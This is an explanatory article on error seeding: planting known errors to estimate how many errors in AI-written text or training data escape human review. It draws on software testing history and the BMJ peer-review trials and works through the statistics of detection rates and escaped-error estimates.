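# Estimating how many errors in AI outputs and training data escape human review

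## Why the errors a review finds do not show how many remain

Error seeding is a method of estimating how many errors a review has missed. Someone plants known errors in the material before the review, counts how many of them the reviewers catch, and infers that the reviewers caught about the same share of the original errors. Software engineers developed the method in the early 1970s for bugs in computer programs. It also suits AI-written text and training data, because people check both and cannot directly see what they missed.

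Suppose a team checks a long AI-written briefing and reports ten errors. The review may have missed one error or ninety, and the count of ten doesn't show which. A falling count is also ambiguous, because if the team reports ten errors in January and four in June, the writing may have improved or the reviewers may have become less attentive.

Even people who think carefully about errors can overlook the ones nobody has found. According to Wikipedia's hoax guideline, *Do not create hoaxes*, editors mark most hoaxes for deletion within a few hours of their creation. But such a count can include only hoaxes that somebody eventually exposed. The same page says that Wikipedia's list of known hoaxes is incomplete because many probably remain undiscovered. If so, the share of all hoaxes marked within a few hours is lower than the share among exposed hoaxes.

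*Software Quality*, a 1998 article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, gives three practical reasons why software testers need to know how many errors remain: they have to decide when to stop looking, they want to know how far to trust the code, and faults left in at delivery become maintenance work later. An editor deciding whether an AI-written briefing needs another round of checking is in much the same position.

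### The terms, in one example

An error is a departure from a standard set in advance, such as a false claim, a label that contradicts the labelling instructions, or a line of code that does not do what the specification requires. Without such a standard, two reviewers can disagree about whether there are any errors to find, so a count of errors means little.

The unit of review is what the reviewer judges, such as a single claim, a whole document, a label or a line of code. The choice of unit greatly affects the error rate. If fifty AI-written documents each contain a hundred claims, and one claim in each document is false, the error rate is one per cent when counted by claim and 100 per cent when counted by document. A reviewer who rejects a document because of one bad sentence has caught the document but may have missed other bad sentences in it.

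Suppose an editor puts ten false statements into an AI-written briefing and keeps a private record of them. These are *planted errors* (also called "seeded" or "injected" errors). The false statements already in the briefing are *natural errors*. The reviewers do not know which errors the editor planted, or how many. Of their 27 objections, five are to planted errors, 20 are to natural errors, and two are to correct statements.

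The *detection rate* is the share of the errors present that a review finds. For the planted errors it is five out of ten, or one half. Many papers call this recall or sensitivity. The *miss rate* is the share that the review does not find, here also one half. The two mistaken objections are *false alarms*. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real, here 20 out of 22. This excludes the planted errors, which would inflate the figure because the editor added them. An *escaped error* is a natural error still present after the review. The five planted errors that the reviewers missed do not count as escaped, because the editor has a record of them and can remove them.

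A reviewer can have high precision and a low detection rate, or the reverse. One who objects only to a single obvious error has perfect precision but may have missed nearly all the others. A reviewer who objects to every sentence misses nothing, but the objections don't help anyone tell the errors from the correct sentences. Most organisations learn something about precision through ordinary work, because somebody has to look into each objection. Hardly anyone rechecks the sentences that drew no objections, so the detection rate stays unknown unless someone sets out to measure it.

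### One division and one assumption

The reviewers found half of the planted errors. If they also found half of the natural ones, the 20 natural errors on their list are half of the total. The *seeding estimate* of the natural errors originally in the briefing is therefore 20 divided by one half, or 40, so about 20 remain.

With only ten planted errors, catching one more would lower the estimate of remaining errors from 20 to 13, and catching one fewer would raise it to 30, so a serious estimate needs a range. The count of natural errors must also be right. The editor knows that the planted errors are errors, but somebody must confirm the others. If the editor mistook the two false alarms for real errors, the same division would give an estimate of 44 natural errors, 22 of them missed.

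A bigger worry is the assumption that reviewers are as likely to find a natural error as a planted one. Suppose they caught half of the planted errors because the editor planted clumsy ones, but only a quarter of the natural errors, which were subtler. Then the 20 natural errors they found came from a total of 80, and 60 remain instead of 20. If the planted errors were the subtler ones and reviewers caught four fifths of the natural errors, only five remain. The reviewers' list is the same in every case, so we can't tell from it which case holds.

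*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, concedes that its starting model, in which every bug in a program is equally likely to be found, "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". There was little hard data, but the general impression was that any debugger would find some bugs quickly, while others were hard for anyone to find. The report lists reasons why difficulty might vary, including the type of instruction, the test data, the technique of the person debugging, and the bug's location, for example inside a loop or behind another bug.

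It also finds that the estimate is too low when some bugs are inherently harder to find than others. A debugger can in practice find only the easier ones, so the estimate leaves out the rest. An underestimate is the more dangerous error for anyone deciding whether to publish or ship something, because they may release it with more errors than they expect.

The simple estimate requires only that reviewers catch the same share of the planted errors as of the natural ones, taken as groups, so individual errors can differ in difficulty. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* shows that the estimate still works if the planted errors have the same mixture of easy, medium and hard as the natural ones. But whoever plants the errors must then know the mixture among the natural errors, most of which nobody has found yet.

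### From radar screens to program bugs

The practice of planting something to see whether people notice it came to programming from air defence. SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the computer system the United States used to watch its airspace for hostile bombers during the Cold War. Operators sat at radar screens for eight hours at a stretch, waiting for something that almost never happened. Tests showed that they needed a certain number of artificial events on their screens to stay alert. Because the system generated those events, it could also score each operator's performance.

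Gerald Weinberg borrowed the practice in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971) and called it "bebugging". A system would insert random errors into a program, record them, and hide the record from the programmer. Weinberg offered the scheme chiefly as a way to train, motivate and assess programmers. This fits a passage, reproduced in the Stanford lecture slides *Debugging*, that describes programming as a complex form of human behaviour that few people had studied as such. He mainly wanted to counter overconfidence. Programmers who knew that somebody else had put errors in their program ought to search more eagerly. He also observed that the rate at which a programmer removed the known errors could be used to estimate the rate for the unknown ones.

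Weinberg also admitted that artificial bugs would imitate real bugs less well than an artificial blip imitates an aircraft. This is the weak point of the assumption that reviewers are equally likely to find planted and real errors. His reasoning raises a second difficulty, though he did not treat it as one. If planted errors keep people alert, reviewers may catch more when errors are planted than they ordinarily do, and the measured detection rate may overstate how well they do in everyday work.

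Harlan Mills of IBM usually gets the credit for the step from rating the programmer to estimating how many bugs remain. *Software Quality* credits him with the technique, citing a 1972 IBM technical report, "On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs". In his procedure, one member of a test team inserts a known number of faults, and the other members then locate as many as they can. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* also names Mills as the source of the first seeding suggestion, though it cites internal memoranda. The credit looks sound for the estimate, but probably not for the idea of planting bugs, since Weinberg's book came out a year before the IBM report (the memoranda could be older).

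The same Air Force report groups Mills's suggestion with much older methods that wildlife specialists use to count fish and animals they cannot see all at once. It credits M. Hyman with a variant that needs no planted errors, in which two people debug the program separately and someone compares their lists. The report is mostly mathematics. It starts from what it calls the "rash assumption" that the process basically works, and leaves testing it on real programs to a later experiment. It also sets aside the new errors that people sometimes introduce when they correct old ones.

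### Breaching experiments, from families to Wikipedia

Sociologists began breaking rules deliberately for their own reasons. Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the unspoken rules by which people make sense of everyday life. People follow these rules without being able to state them, so Garfinkel had his students break them and watch what happened. Some students went home and behaved like lodgers, polite and distant. Their families were bewildered and angry, and accused them of being selfish or mean. Other students tried to bargain over fixed-price goods. *Researching the Real World*, a guide to research methods from Quality Research International, explains that these are called breaching experiments because they breach shared assumptions.

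Garfinkel preferred to call his experiments demonstrations. He wanted to make a hidden rule visible, and one mother's outrage was enough to do that. The psychologist Stanley Milgram later measured how often people react to a breach. In the 1980s, his team cut into 129 queues around New York and recorded whether anyone objected. Someone objected 54% of the time when there was a single intruder, but only 5% of the time when two of Milgram's associates were also standing passively in the line. The other people in the queue presumably saw the intruder about equally well in both conditions. Counting only reactions therefore misses people who noticed the breach and let it pass, just as counting only the errors reviewers report misses false statements they noticed but didn't mention.

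On Wikipedia, the term at first had a meaning closer to Garfinkel's. A 2006 copy of Wikipedia's disruption guideline, *Do not disrupt Wikipedia to illustrate a point*, warns contributors who dislike a rule against "some form of breaching experiment", meaning applying the rule absurdly elsewhere to show how bad it is. Planting misinformation to test whether editors would catch it appears under a later heading, as a related nuisance that wastes everyone's time.

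By 2010 the two had merged, at least for some contributors. In *Wikimedia Ethics/Ethical Breaching Experiments*, a page on Wikipedia's sister site Wikiversity, the pseudonymous Privatemusings (2010) asked whether breaching experiments could teach something useful without doing harm, even if they broke the letter or the spirit of the disruption guideline. The examples were fabrications in Wikipedia. One person boasted of two fake biographies that had stood for more than six months, and an April Fools' Day article on a "Himalayan Panda" had lasted nearly as long. The suggestions for new experiments included articles on nonexistent companies and species. Wikiversity deleted the page on 12 March 2010 and, after a change of title, again three days later.

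People ran such tests both before and after that page appeared. Willison (2004), in the blog entry *31st August 2004*, noted that editors had spotted all 13 of Alex Halavais's deliberate errors within hours. Magnus (2023), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, repeated one of his own tests, with similar results.

Wikipedia's hoax guideline suggests testing the encyclopedia without planting errors, by finding inaccurate statements already in it, checking how long they have stood, and correcting them. This harms nobody, and because the errors are natural, the tester doesn't need to worry about whether planted errors resemble real ones. But the test covers only the errors the tester finds, so, like the ten-item list, it doesn't show how many remain.

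### How good, how many, how far

People have used radar blips, planted bugs and fake biographies to answer different questions, even though the three look like one technique. An answer to one question is often mistaken for an answer to another.

SAGE's artificial aircraft measured how good the operators were. A detection rate measures how well particular people find a particular kind of error under particular conditions, not how many errors the material contains. Reviewers who catch half of all errors will leave two in a briefing that started with four and two hundred in one that started with four hundred.

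Mills wanted to know how many errors remained in a particular program. Estimating this requires both the detection rate and the number of natural errors found in the same material, so a rate measured on last year's documents is unreliable for this year's. If the AI system that writes the briefings has changed since then, its errors may be rarer but harder to spot. The old rate would then underestimate how many errors remain in the new briefings.

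The number of errors that escape review differs from the number that reach a reader or a model. An error in an appendix that nobody opens reaches no one, but an error on a web page that occurs a thousand times in a training corpus, the body of text from which a model learns, can reach the model a thousand times. Even an error that reviewers caught can get through if nobody acts on the objection or if people read the text before it is corrected. On a public site like Wikipedia, the useful measure is therefore often the *survival time*, meaning how long a false claim stands before someone removes or flags it. Editors who catch every planted claim within a day have a detection rate of 100%, but anyone who read those pages before the claims were caught still read something false.

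## Choosing and planting errors that resemble real ones

Testers can't match planted errors to natural ones perfectly while most natural errors are still undiscovered. But they can usually keep the mismatch small and work out whether it makes the estimate too high or too low.

### Deciding what to plant

Suppose an editor has forty AI-written briefings to publish and wants to know how many false claims will get past the reviewers. The editor first chooses a unit of review, here a single factual claim, and then sorts the possible errors into classes, such as wrong figures, misattributed statements, overstated conclusions, contradictions, and omissions. Reviewers find some kinds of error far more often than others, so a single average detection rate can mislead.

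The editor then needs to know how common each class is among natural errors. A list built from past corrections and complaints over-represents errors that are easy to spot or embarrassing enough to complain about, because it includes only those that somebody caught and reported. Many people who notice an error never report it. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on the weaknesses of established journals, cites a survey in which 59% of oncologists had noticed errors in cancer publications but only 13% had reported one.

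Tracing every claim in five of the forty briefings to its original document, with no time limit, gives a better sample of errors. This check will find errors that the ordinary review would have missed, though probably not all of them. If half of the errors it finds are misattributed statements, and the corrections list contains hardly any, the editor should plant more misattributions than the list suggests.

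The planted errors should also be wrong in the same way as the natural ones. If the known wrong figures mostly come from the wrong year, last year's figure is a better imitation than a random number. The editor can also reuse natural errors by restoring the original mistake to a passage that somebody has since corrected. These errors are realistic, but if all the planted errors come from the corrections list, the measured detection rate will be too high because reviewers have already caught those errors once.

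Omissions need separate treatment because they leave no false sentence for a reviewer to object to. To plant one, the editor deletes a qualification or an awkward finding and smooths the text around the gap. The deletion counts as an error only if some standard required the missing material. In medical journals, one such standard is CONSORT, a checklist of what a report of a randomised controlled trial (an experiment that assigns patients to treatments at random) should contain. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) advises reviewers to use it. The editor of the briefings would need something similar, perhaps a rule that every forecast must come with its source and its range. An editor who plants only false sentences can measure the detection rate only for those. If omissions are harder to notice, as seems likely, applying that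 rate to them will underestimate how many escape.

### Checking, placing and recording the errors

Before the review starts, a second expert who did not write the planted errors checks that each one is wrong, since an invented figure can turn out to be correct. The expert also checks that a reviewer could find each error from the material supplied. For example, a false statement about a confidential contract is no use if the reviewers cannot see the contract.

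This second check narrows what the estimate covers, because some natural errors in the briefings may also be impossible to discover from the material supplied. If the editor plants no errors of this kind, the detection rate applies only to natural errors that reviewers had some chance of catching, and the estimate leaves out the rest.

The second expert should also check whether a planted error creates inconsistencies elsewhere. Changing one number in a table may make the total wrong and contradict the summary, which gives reviewers three chances to catch a single error. If natural errors of that class don't usually create such inconsistencies, the editor should change the total and the summary too, and count all the changes as one error.

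The editor must also decide where to plant the errors. An editor who picks the spots by instinct will probably choose striking passages, which reviewers are likely to read most closely. Random placement avoids this, but drawing from the whole text at once can mix serious errors with trivial ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Beyond Imitation*, where they built a test for AI systems that review research papers. They first chose random sentences and had an AI model rewrite the surrounding paragraph to create a contradiction. The model sometimes altered a claim in the abstract and sometimes a minor detail of the implementation, and these errors should not carry the same weight. They then mapped how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depended on one another, and planted contradictions at different distances from the main claims. The systems they tested generally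 caught fewer contradictions as the distance grew. For the briefings, the editor can get much the same benefit by listing the eligible passages in each class, marking how serious an error in each passage would be, and drawing at random from each list.

The choice of document can also affect the detection rate. Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent 210 reviewers at two journals one of two versions of a report on a randomised trial. The versions differed only in how they described the main finding. According to the European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), reviewers detected more errors when the paper reported no difference between the treatments than when it reported a positive result. So an editor who plants errors only in briefings with unwelcome conclusions may measure a higher detection rate than reviewers achieve on briefings with welcome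 ones.

The editor then writes a key that lists, for each planted error, the original wording, the altered wording, the location, the class and the evidence that the altered version is wrong. Someone who takes no part in the review should hold the sealed key.

For each briefing, some reviewers should receive a clean copy, which has no planted errors but may still contain natural ones. The editor can then compare the natural errors that reviewers find in the clean and altered copies. If reviewers of the altered copies find more, the planting has probably made them more watchful. Clean copies also show how often reviewers object to the original wording of a passage that the editor altered in the other copies. Some reviewers who seem to catch a planted error might have objected to that passage anyway.

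The editor must decide what counts as a detection before reading any reviews. Suppose the editor has changed a source's "may reduce costs" to "reduces costs", and a reviewer writes that the section on costs needs more support. An editor who hopes the reviewers did well may be tempted to count that as a catch. How strictly a criticism must match the error can change the result considerably. Teo and colleagues tested their system on withdrawn papers with known faults, and it caught 16% of the faults when its criticism had to match the stated reason for withdrawal exactly, and 26% when a similar concern was enough.

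Scorers make mistakes too. Teo and colleagues used an AI model to decide whether a review had identified the planted contradiction. The model almost never credited a review of an unaltered paper with finding one, but it recognised only about 87% of the cases in which their system had caught the contradiction. With that scorer, a true detection rate of 60% would appear as about 52%. If someone else confirms the natural errors and misses none, the understated rate will make the estimate of escaped errors too high. A reasonable safeguard is to have two people score each review independently, without knowing who wrote it.

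Finally, the planted errors have to be removed. The safest way is to keep an untouched master copy of each briefing, run the review on a duplicate, and copy only the corrections of real errors into the master. Removing planted errors from the reviewed copy is riskier, because reviewers may have edited the sentences around them. Either way, a second person should check the final text against every entry in the key and make sure nobody has forwarded or stored the altered copies as real ones.

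### What the *BMJ* found when it planted errors

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, followed much of this procedure in a trial of whether training improves peer review, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). The researchers took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of different ways to organise clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and any mention of the location, and inserted 14 errors into each paper, nine major and five minor. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part and received the papers one at a time over several months, with the journal's standard guidance and three weeks for each review.

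Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, their later analysis of the errors, that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. A typical reviewer therefore missed about two thirds of the major errors. Reviewers found a smaller share of the minor errors, averaging between 0.85 and 1.09 of the five, or roughly a fifth, according to Houghton. Pooling the two classes would give a detection rate that is too low for major errors and too high for minor ones.

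Reviewers also found some major errors more readily than others. In all three papers, they most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study. So even "major errors in a medical trial" is too broad a class to have one detection rate.

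Training helped a little. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received exercises to work through alone, and a control group received no training. The table shows the average number of major errors, out of nine, that each group found.

| Group | First paper, before training | Second paper | Third paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | about 2.6 | 2.13 | 2.71 |
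| Workshop | about 2.6 | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Self-taught package | about 2.6 | 3.14 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, the trained groups found nearly one more error than the control group. By the third, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier performance and multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained group improved more. The trained groups' averages also rose slightly, so there was no clear sign that they had forgotten what they learned. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, also concluded from its own literature search that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

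The control group's average fell from about 2.6 to 2.13 and then rose to 2.71, even though the group received no training. Some of this may reflect effort, practice or people dropping out, but the papers probably also differed in difficulty. A detection rate from one document is therefore an unreliable predictor of the rate for the next, even with the same reviewers and the same number of planted errors.

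The reviewers who took part may also have been better than average. Only 48% of those whom Schroter and colleagues considered for the trial were eligible and agreed to join. Participants who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who reviewed at least one more. An editor who tests only volunteers, or counts only those who finish, will probably overestimate the detection rate for reviewers as a whole.

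An earlier trial at the *BMJ* produced similar results. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, modified a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers to test whether hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports improved detection. Neither did, and the 221 reviewers who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, later recalled that the paper contained eight inserted errors and that nobody spotted more than five, according to a letter in Times Higher Education. He gave the number of reviewers as 300, which matches neither figure from the trial, so he may have been writing from memory.

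Both trials measured how well individual reviewers performed. They weren't designed to estimate how many natural errors the papers contained, and they don't give the detection rate of a journal that sends each paper to several people. An editor should decide at the start whether to measure the detection rate of one reviewer or of the whole process.

### Reviewers who stop early

The letter in Times Higher Education was written by one of the reviewers in the earlier *BMJ* trial, who hadn't known it was an experiment. The reviewer told the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller account. A scorer would record at least three misses out of eight, and probably five, but the reviewer may have noticed more flaws than the review mentioned.

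It is reasonable to stop reviewing a paper after finding a fatal flaw. Del Mar and Hoffmann tell reviewers who find one to stop, focus the report on it, and say that they have not reviewed the rest. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

But early stopping probably doesn't explain most of the misses. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had less reason to stop early, yet Schroter and colleagues found that they identified fewer errors than reviewers who did. They may have noticed some errors and thought them too small to mention, but they clearly had not found enough to recommend rejecting papers that the researchers thought deserved it.

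When reviewers stop early, their detection rate understates their ability. It can still give a good estimate of how many errors remain, because a reviewer who abandons a briefing halfway misses both the planted and the natural errors in the second half. But if reviewers list the worst errors first and the planted ones are the worst, the estimate will be too low, because they report the planted errors and stop before listing the natural ones.

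The editor can reduce the problem by planting errors that are no more serious than the natural ones and asking reviewers to mark how far they read. Asking for a complete list of errors also helps, but only if reviewers will get the same instruction in everyday work. Otherwise, the test measures a more thorough review than the briefings normally receive.

### How many errors to plant

Planting more errors makes the estimated detection rate more precise, but people search differently when there are many to find. Schroter and colleagues point out that *BMJ* reviewers would not usually receive papers as poor as the ones in the trial.

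The best evidence on this comes from visual search, the kind of task that airport baggage screeners and radiologists perform. *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, published in *Nature* in 2005 by the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for a target object in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target become quicker to decide that an image doesn't contain one.

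If the same thing happened with the briefings, the editor would badly underestimate how many errors escape. Suppose reviewers catch 93% of errors in a text full of planted ones but only 70% in ordinary briefings. In ordinary briefings with 100 errors, they would find 70. Dividing 70 by 0.93, the detection rate from the test, gives an estimate of about 75 errors, so the editor would believe that about five had escaped when 30 had.

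How far the effect carries over to documents is uncertain. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many of the misses came from pressing the wrong key too quickly. When volunteers could correct their last response, they caught many of their mistakes. Someone reviewing a briefing can go back to an earlier paragraph, so the effect may be weaker there. But a reviewer who skimmed a paragraph because the previous fifty were fine has no particular reason to go back to it.

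When a document contains many planted errors, reviewers also catch more of its natural errors, so an estimate for that document may still be sound. But it would be a mistake to apply the same detection rate to ordinary documents with few errors. The editor can avoid most of this problem by spreading the planted errors thinly. With forty planted errors and forty briefings, the editor could put one or two errors in each of thirty briefings and none in the other ten. Putting all forty in four briefings would take less work, but reviewers would soon realise something was wrong.

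### What to tell the reviewers

Reviewers may look harder, as Weinberg hoped programmers would, if they know that a document contains planted errors. But if nobody tells them, they may feel deceived when they find out, and they will have spent time on a document that the editor sabotaged.

The *BMJ* trials used both approaches. Schroter and colleagues told reviewers the papers were part of a study. They thought this might have led reviewers to make less effort because the task was artificial, or more because somebody was watching. In the earlier trial, Godlee and colleagues included one group that didn't know it was in a study and another that differed only in knowing. They found no significant differences between groups, but their main figures combine these two, so the result is only weak evidence that knowing makes little difference. Knowing about a study is also different from knowing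 that someone has planted errors.

Schroter and colleagues report that a few reviewers found the original papers through bibliographic searches. Some of these reviewers assumed that a published paper must be good, which would lower detection, while others realised that someone had deliberately corrupted their copy and looked harder. Teo and colleagues mention a similar weakness in their own test, because an AI system could in principle find the original paper online and compare the two versions. Unpublished documents avoid this problem, so the editor should plant errors in the briefings before they go out.

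A standing notice seems the best compromise. When reviewers start the job, the editor tells them that some documents will contain planted errors, but not which documents, how many errors or when. After each test, the editor tells them what was planted and how they did. Because the notice is permanent, any extra alertness it causes is also present in everyday work, so the measured detection rate applies to ordinary review. If the editor gave notice only for the week of the test, the measured rate would be too high for other weeks.

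### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

Even a carefully written planted error may stand out. Teo and colleagues asked human raters to judge 50 of the contradictions that their AI model had inserted into research papers. The raters found that 34% did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. The researchers suspect that poor fit is partly unavoidable, because a contradiction can disrupt a passage even when a person writes it.

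They argue that these flaws should make the planted errors easier to find, and their results are consistent with this. Their system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claim, counting an error as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. It caught at most 26% of the real mistakes in the withdrawn papers. If this gap came entirely from the artificial wording, a seeding estimate based on such contradictions would miss most of the remaining errors.

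But the two sets of papers differ in other ways. The planted contradictions were in papers on AI, the field the review systems were designed for, whereas most of the withdrawn papers came from theoretical mathematics and physics. Some authors' explanations for withdrawing their papers were vague, which made it hard to tell whether a review had found the right fault. Artificial wording probably accounts for some of the gap, but these figures don't show how much.

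In an AI-written briefing, a planted error that sounds AI-generated doesn't stand out by its style, because the text around it sounds the same. A false sentence that an editor writes by hand may stand out, and any planted error still can if it fits poorly with the sentences around it. To test for such differences, the editor can mix planted errors with confirmed natural ones and ask someone who hasn't seen the key to sort them. If that person can do it reliably, the planted errors need more work. The editor can also compare detection rates for the smooth planted errors and the clumsy ones. If reviewers catch the clumsy ones much more often, the rate for the smooth ones is the safer guide to how often they catch real errors.

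Software researchers have studied realism for longer, because they often use artificial faults to judge how good automated tests are. Commonly, a program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and each altered version is called a mutant. In 2005, James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche compared mutants with real faults and faults inserted by hand, in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* The mutants behaved much like the real faults, but the hand-inserted faults seemed harder to detect. Someone trying to write a good planted error may therefore make it too subtle, which would make the estimate of escaped errors too high.

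In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), René Just and colleagues studied a larger collection of 357 real faults from five open-source programs. For 73% of these faults, tests that exposed the fault also caught additional mutants. Another 10% would have needed better or new kinds of mutant, and the remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults.

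Mike Papadakis and colleagues challenged that correlation in their 2018 paper *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* They argued that larger test sets catch both more mutants and more real faults, and found that the correlation was weak once they controlled for size. They still found that the test sets that caught the most mutants were better at finding real faults than randomly chosen sets of the same size.

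These studies concern automated tests, so they are only indirect evidence about human reviewers. But the dispute matters for counting escaped errors, because artificial faults can show which of two sets of tests is better and still give a poor estimate of how many real faults either one would miss. The 17% of real faults with no artificial counterpart are a particular worry, because a planted set that contains nothing like them gives no information about how often they escape. If they are harder to catch than the rest, the estimate will be too low. If an editor finds an error in the thorough check that is unlike any in the planted set, the editor should add a class for it or state that the estimate does not cover errors of that kind.

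## Calculating the detection rate and the number of escaped errors

Once the reviews are in, the editor of the forty briefings needs three counts. The first, S, is the number of planted errors, which is in the key. The second, s, is the number of planted errors that reviewers caught, which comes from the scorers. The third, n, is the number of natural errors that reviewers found and somebody then confirmed as errors. Suppose S is 40, s is 26 and n is 52.

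The detection rate, d = s/S, is 26/40, or 0.65. If the reviewers caught natural errors at the same rate, then n = d × N, where N is the unknown total of natural errors, and so

N = n/d = 52/0.65 = 80.

The escaped errors are the total minus the ones found:

N − n = n(1 − d)/d = 52 × 0.35/0.65 = 28.

A simple proportion gives the same answer. The reviewers missed 14 planted errors for every 26 they caught. They caught 52 natural errors, which is twice 26, so they probably missed about 28, which is twice 14.

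Without the planted errors, the 52 would be consistent with almost any total. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) proves a general version of this for a factory inspector who misses some defects. The inspector's counts depend only on the defect rate multiplied by the detection rate, so inspecting more items can't separate the two rates. Planted errors make it possible to measure the detection rate separately.

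### Subtracting the planted errors

The number of escaped errors should be calculated from the natural errors found, but people often use the total number of finds, which includes planted errors. Suppose an editor plants 15 errors, and the reviewers find 35 errors, six of them planted. The detection rate is 6/15, or 0.4. Dividing the 29 natural finds by 0.4 gives an estimated 72.5 natural errors, of which 43.5 escaped. Dividing all 35 finds by 0.4 gives 87.5 errors, of which 52.5 escaped, but that figure includes the nine planted errors that nobody found.

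*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* estimates the total number of bugs from all the finds, then subtracts the planted ones. In its example, a debugger finds 25 bugs, including six of the 20 planted. The estimated total is 25 × 20/6, or 83, and subtracting the 20 planted bugs leaves 63. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, avoids the subtraction by scaling up only the natural defects found. In his example, testers find 600 natural defects and 31 of 50 planted ones, so the estimated natural total is 50/31 × 600, or about 967. The two methods are algebraically identical, but the first is easier to get wrong.

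### How much chance could change the answer

With 25 catches instead of 26, the estimate of escaped errors would have been 31, and with 27 it would have been 25. Luck could easily change the count by several catches, so the editor needs a range for d.

The Wilson interval, a standard choice, contains every detection rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. At the 95% level, a rate d belongs in the interval if it is within 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/40) of the observed 0.65. For 26 out of 40, the interval runs from 0.495 to 0.779. In the formula, a rate of 0.495 gives 53 escaped errors and a rate of 0.779 gives 15. The range extends much further above 28 than below it because a given drop in the detection rate adds more escaped errors when the rate is already low.

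This lopsidedness also makes the simple formula a little too high on average. An unluckily low count of planted catches inflates the estimate more than a luckily high count deflates it. The Air Force report corrects for this by adding one to several of the counts. For natural errors, its correction simplifies to

N = n(S + 1)/(s + 1),

which gives 79 for the briefings instead of 80. In the report's own example, a program contains 270 bugs, 60 of them marked, and a debugger finds 60. The uncorrected estimate averages 284 over many imagined repetitions and the corrected one averages 270. The correction matters more when there are few planted errors. With ten planted, five caught and 20 natural errors found, it lowers the estimated total from 40 to about 37.

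The range of 15 to 53 is still too narrow, because it accounts for chance in how many planted errors the reviewers caught but not in how many natural ones they caught. If the briefings contained 80 natural errors and the true detection rate were 0.65, reviewers would find 52 on average, but the count would typically vary by about four from one review to another. Planting more errors can't remove this uncertainty, since even an editor who knew d exactly would have to allow for roughly 16 to 42 escaped errors after seeing 52 finds.

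A short simulation can include both kinds of luck:

1. Draw a plausible detection rate. If the editor starts with no opinion about d, Bayes' rule says to draw it from a beta distribution with parameters 27 and 15, which are the 26 catches and 14 misses with one added to each.
2. Imagine natural errors passing the reviewers one at a time, each caught with that probability, and count how many slip past before the 52nd catch. (Statisticians call this a draw from a negative binomial distribution.)
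3. Repeat both steps many thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the counts.

The estimate ranges from about 11 to 59 escaped errors, with a median of 28. The chance that more than 40 escaped is roughly one in six, which may be more useful to an editor deciding whether to order another round of checking.

The simulation assumes very little about the total in advance (technically, the prior probability of a total N is proportional to 1/N). An editor with good records can improve the estimate by including them in the calculation. If thorough audits of earlier briefings usually found about two errors in each, a total near 80 is more believable than one near 110. McConnell informally makes a similar comparison for an imaginary program. Its earlier releases had 7 and 9.5 defects per thousand lines of code, which suggests 700 to 1,000 defects in the new release, and the seeding estimate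 of 967 falls within that range.

### When reviewers catch everything or nothing

Suppose the reviewers catch all 30 of 30 planted errors. The formula gives a detection rate of 1 and no escaped errors, but the true miss rate may still be about 10%. Reviewers who miss one error in ten would catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time. The highest miss rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect score is 9.5%. Dividing three by the number of planted errors gives a quick approximation of this limit, known as the rule of three. If the reviewers had also found 52 natural errors, a miss rate of 9.5% would mean that five or six had escaped.

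The same reasoning applies to any count of zero. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested an AI system for reviewing code and found no false claims among 178. Kwon reports a "rule-of-three" limit of about 2.1%, but that is the upper end of the Wilson interval. The rule of three gives 3/178, or 1.7%. Kwon also declines to treat the figure as a real upper limit, since it depends on the claims being independent and the checking being complete.

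If the reviewers catch none of the planted errors, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. The Air Force report counts half an error as caught in this case, a choice it describes as arbitrary. A better option is to report a lower limit on the number of errors. If reviewers caught none of 40 planted errors, their detection rate is probably below about 7%. Finding five natural errors would then suggest that the material contains about 70 or more. But if reviewers missed every planted error and still found dozens of natural ones, the planted errors were probably much harder to find, and the editor should replace them before trying again.

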